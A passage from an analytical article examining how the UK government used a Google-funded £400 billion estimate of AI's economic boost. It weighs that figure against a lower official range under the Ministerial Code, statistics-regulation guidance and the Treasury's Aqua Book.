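As Stan pointed out, Narayan did not withdraw the £400 billion figure. He also did not call it wrong or explain why a government agency was still using it in March 2026, four months after ministers started giving Parliament a much lower range.

The headline on Stan's story, "UK now puts AI's 2030 boost at £120bn, not the £400bn", therefore goes a little further than the answer. So does her opening statement that the government "now expects" AI to add £55 billion to £140 billion. Narayan wrote that AI "could" add that much, and DSIT's calculation shows what would happen if firms adopted AI at certain speeds, without predicting that they will.

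Spencer hadn't asked Narayan to withdraw anything, and ministers had never formally adopted the figure, which was in Clifford's name. But Narayan could have settled the matter by adding one sentence telling departments to use the newer range. Because he didn't, an official drafting a press release about AI training could still cite the Action Plan for £400 billion without contradicting him.

### Other questions in Parliament

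Spencer's question appears to be the first in Parliament about where the figure came from, and there seems to have been no follow-up by early December. Peers had often asked more broadly what AI would do for growth or productivity. Ministers answered at least six such questions between April 2025 and April 2026, each time with an estimate based on the IMF's or the OECD's work. In April 2025, three months after the Action Plan came out, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch replied for DSIT that Britain could see productivity gains of "up to 1.5 percent annually", the IMF's figure (UK Parliament).

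The officials who drafted these answers used other numbers, even though the £400 billion figure was in their own department's best-known AI document. They may have trusted it less, or they may have left it out because the peers had asked for the government's assessment and Clifford's figure wasn't one. The £400 billion figure spread mainly through the plan and press releases, which get less scrutiny than a reply to Parliament.

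MPs and peers had also begun to question other large AI figures. In March 2026 an MP asked for a breakdown of the £100 billion in private investment that the government said the AI sector had attracted since 2024, including how much companies would spend in Britain. Narayan, then a junior minister, began his reply with Britain's international ranking (UK Parliament). The same month, a peer asked how the government verifies investment claims about big AI projects. Lloyd began by saying that investment decisions "are a matter for private companies" (UK Parliament).

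### The reaction

There has been little public reaction beyond the news stories. Google, Public First, select committees, peers and the research institutes that follow AI policy do not appear to have commented on the answer. The source had been public for three years and a written answer is easy to miss, so their silence isn't evidence that they were satisfied with it.

### Does it matter that Google paid?

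The obvious complaint is that the government relied on research paid for by a company with an interest in the policy. Google sells AI, and the report contained its requests to government. Public First also had good reason not to disappoint Google, even if nobody there asked for a particular number. Google has hired it repeatedly, most recently for reports on Google's impact in Britain in 2025 and on Korea in 2026.

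The best evidence that funding affects results comes from medicine. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research. They found that studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to report favourable results than other studies, and differences in study quality, as usually measured, didn't account for this. Economic modelling probably leaves more room for this kind of bias, because a consultant can try several assumptions and publish one, whereas researchers normally register a drug trial's protocol in advance.

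For AI, the evidence is thinner. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body funded by the Nuffield Foundation, published a briefing in May 2026 on claims about AI and productivity in public services. The problems it identified included industry influence on research and the selective use of positive findings, according to Civil Service World's *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*. Sumedha Deshmukh, the lead author, described "a much more mixed picture than the headline figures suggest". The briefing came out five months before Narayan's answer and is about the public sector, so it isn't a judgment on the £400 billion figure. It also doesn't measure how much funding affects results.

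The institute criticised government as well as companies. Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings* lists government communications alongside industry reports among the material that presents AI as a way to cut costs and boost growth. In Global Government Forum's *Measuring up*, the institute noted that the government's own estimates of AI's savings and productivity benefits in public services run up to £45 billion a year.

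The public sector produces about a fifth of GDP, or nearly £600 billion a year, so £45 billion is about 7.5% of its output, compared with DSIT's central estimate of 4.1% for the whole economy in 2030. The comparison is rough, because the £45 billion is a maximum and may refer to a later year. But it suggests that officials can produce a very optimistic figure without funding from a technology company.

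On the day the Action Plan came out, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR) repeated its own estimate that AI could add up to £306 billion a year to GDP, about three quarters of Public First's figure. Public First published only a good outcome, but IPPR's *Government’s AI Action Plan is a first step* (2025) also gives the other end of the range, in which eight million people lose their jobs and GDP doesn't grow.

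Google's money most plausibly made a difference in the choice of what to estimate. All three reports it paid for, on the UK, the EU and Canada, estimate AI's potential benefit and give no low case. A client who wants to show what AI could do for a country doesn't need to influence the modelling, because it can simply ask for an estimate of the potential instead of a forecast. Google's funding can't explain why the British figure was so high, since the EU and Canadian reports estimated gains half as large relative to the economy.

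Google's report disclosed the company's role, Public First described its method, and the plan cited the report by its full title. These facts rule out a cover-up, but they are a weaker defence of how the government used the figure. The government's documents didn't repeat Google's disclosure. The method note was incomplete, so citing it couldn't show that the number was sound. Google's funding was a good reason to check the estimate carefully, and there is no public sign that anyone did.

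### Google's requests and Clifford's recommendations

The best evidence that Google shaped the Action Plan would be a recommendation in it that Google wanted and few others did. Google's most distinctive requests were a points-based National Skills Service and a target for research spending above the OECD average, and neither is in the plan. The closest match among the more unusual ideas is making officials account for their effect on innovation. Google wanted the government to assess how new policies would affect innovation, while Clifford recommended that existing regulators report every year on how they had enabled AI-driven innovation and growth (UK government).

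Clifford recommended increasing the computing capacity of the public AI research system twentyfold by 2030. That would help researchers much as Google's proposed research cloud would, but university scientists had wanted more computing power for years, independently of Google.

Google could also put its case to the government through ordinary channels. Kyle had told MPs that Clifford would consult academic, industry and civil society experts, and in his foreword to the plan he promised to work "closely with the world's leading AI companies". The government was therefore open to companies' arguments whether or not it used their statistics. Some overlap between the two sets of proposals was likely even if Google did not persuade Clifford of anything.

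Clifford's later career has raised a separate concern about AI companies' influence. On 4 September 2026 Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about Clifford's appointment to a "global lobbying role" at the AI company Anthropic. She called his intention to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). He had quit as chair by the time Narayan's answer made the news, according to an earlier report that Stan links to. Onwurah's letter doesn't mention the £400 billion, and Clifford took the Anthropic job long after finishing the plan, so the job is no evidence that he favoured Google in it.

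### The Ministerial Code

Three sets of rules apply to how ministers use outside figures, and the Ministerial Code is the best known. Keir Starmer's version, in force when the Action Plan came out, requires ministers to give Parliament accurate and truthful information and correct any accidental error at the earliest opportunity. A minister who knowingly misleads Parliament is expected to offer to resign.

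The code probably didn't require anyone to correct the £400 billion. The plan is a command paper, so a minister formally presented it to Parliament (UK government), but governments often present independent reviews this way without endorsing every number in them. Clifford also wrote that AI "could" add the money, and a lower estimate made later doesn't make that statement false.

Lloyd's answer of 16 March is a clearer case. She attributed to the OECD a range that doesn't match its paper, and if that was a mistake, the code required a correction. Parallel Parliament, which republishes the official record, shows no correction, though the official version may have one. The apparent error matters less than the £400 billion figure, because her answer gave the usual amounts in pounds, but the rule is meant for factual errors of this kind in replies to Parliament.

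### The statistics regulator's guidance

The UK Statistics Authority oversees official statistics, and its regulatory arm is the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR). The authority told a parliamentary committee that its legal duties include "publicly challenging the misuse of statistics" (UK Statistics Authority, 2025). In practice, the OSR or the authority's chair writes an open letter to the minister or department concerned. Neither can fine anyone or force a department to take down a press release, but ministers dislike receiving such letters. Anyone can raise a concern, and the OSR reviews these cases each year in reports such as its *Annual Review of Casework 2024/25* (2025).

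The strictest rules cover only official statistics. DSIT's statement of compliance with the Code of Practice for Statistics, for example, applies to statistics the department produces. Public First's estimate is not an official statistic, and DSIT's range, which the department published in an explainer about training courses, doesn't appear to be one either.

The OSR's guidance on what it calls "intelligent transparency" is broader. When ministers or departments quote a figure in public, people should be able to find out where it came from, look at the data or method, and understand its limits. Different uses of the £400 billion would score very differently on this:

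- The Action Plan gave a source that readers could find. It left out the limits, including Google's own condition that the gain would come "under the right conditions". Who paid for the estimate was also relevant context.
- Skills England's headline about a "£400bn AI skills gap" is the worst case, since no one had ever estimated such a gap. A link to the source would not have fixed that.
- The apprenticeship press release of March 2026 gave no source at all.

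The government's lower range is also open to question. For the first ten weeks after ministers gave it to Parliament, nobody outside government could check how the OECD's percentages had been converted into pounds.

These standards apply more directly to Skills England, a government agency speaking for itself, than to Clifford, an outside adviser writing an independent report. The Action Plan has received most of the attention, but the agency's press releases are harder to defend.

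### The Aqua Book

The Aqua Book is the government's guidance on producing analysis that ministers can rely on. The Treasury first published it in 2015, after mistakes in financial modelling helped cause the collapse of the competition for the West Coast rail franchise. It lists the qualities of good analysis, which can be used to assess the two estimates.

| Quality | Public First's £400 billion | The government's £55–140 billion |
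|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | No, because the step from tasks to pounds is missing | Yes, from the inputs in DSIT's explainer |
| Independent and objective | Google paid for it and wanted policy changes | DSIT was promoting AI adoption, but the growth rates came from OECD economists |
| Grounded in reality | A language model scored the tasks, with no published check against human judgement | Experiments supplied the gain per task, but the 5% adoption rate for 2024 is an estimate based partly on other countries' data, not a survey result |
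| Clear about uncertainty | One figure | A range, though the gain per task is the same in every case |
| Robust | No published test of other assumptions | Three cases, of which the highest is the most sensitive to the method |

The Aqua Book also gives different people the jobs of commissioning an analysis, carrying it out, and checking that it is fit for its purpose. Google commissioned the £400 billion estimate and Public First produced it. An official should have checked the figure when it went into a government document, but it isn't clear that anyone did.

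Under the guidance, the effort spent on checking should be proportionate to what depends on the result, so how much was required here is debatable. Clifford's three recommendations on business adoption would have made sense with a much smaller number, so a full audit of Public First's model would have been excessive. But a quick comparison with other research would have raised doubts. In the passage that Enterprise Nation quoted in 2023, Public First wrote that generative AI might boost growth by more than the whole personal computer or internet revolution. In their earlier paper, published in 2024, the OECD economists estimated the gain from AI at 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year, compared with 2.6% a year in Public First's report. An official who noticed the difference could have added a range to the sentence in the plan, or at least Google's name to the footnote.

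The government's new AI Economics Institute could do this work. The Treasury and DSIT launched it in June 2026 to study AI's effects on the economy, including productivity, under different scenarios, according to Influence's *June AI policy update* (2026). DSIT was abolished a month later. Narayan didn't mention the institute in his answer, and DSIT had calculated the range he gave before the institute existed.
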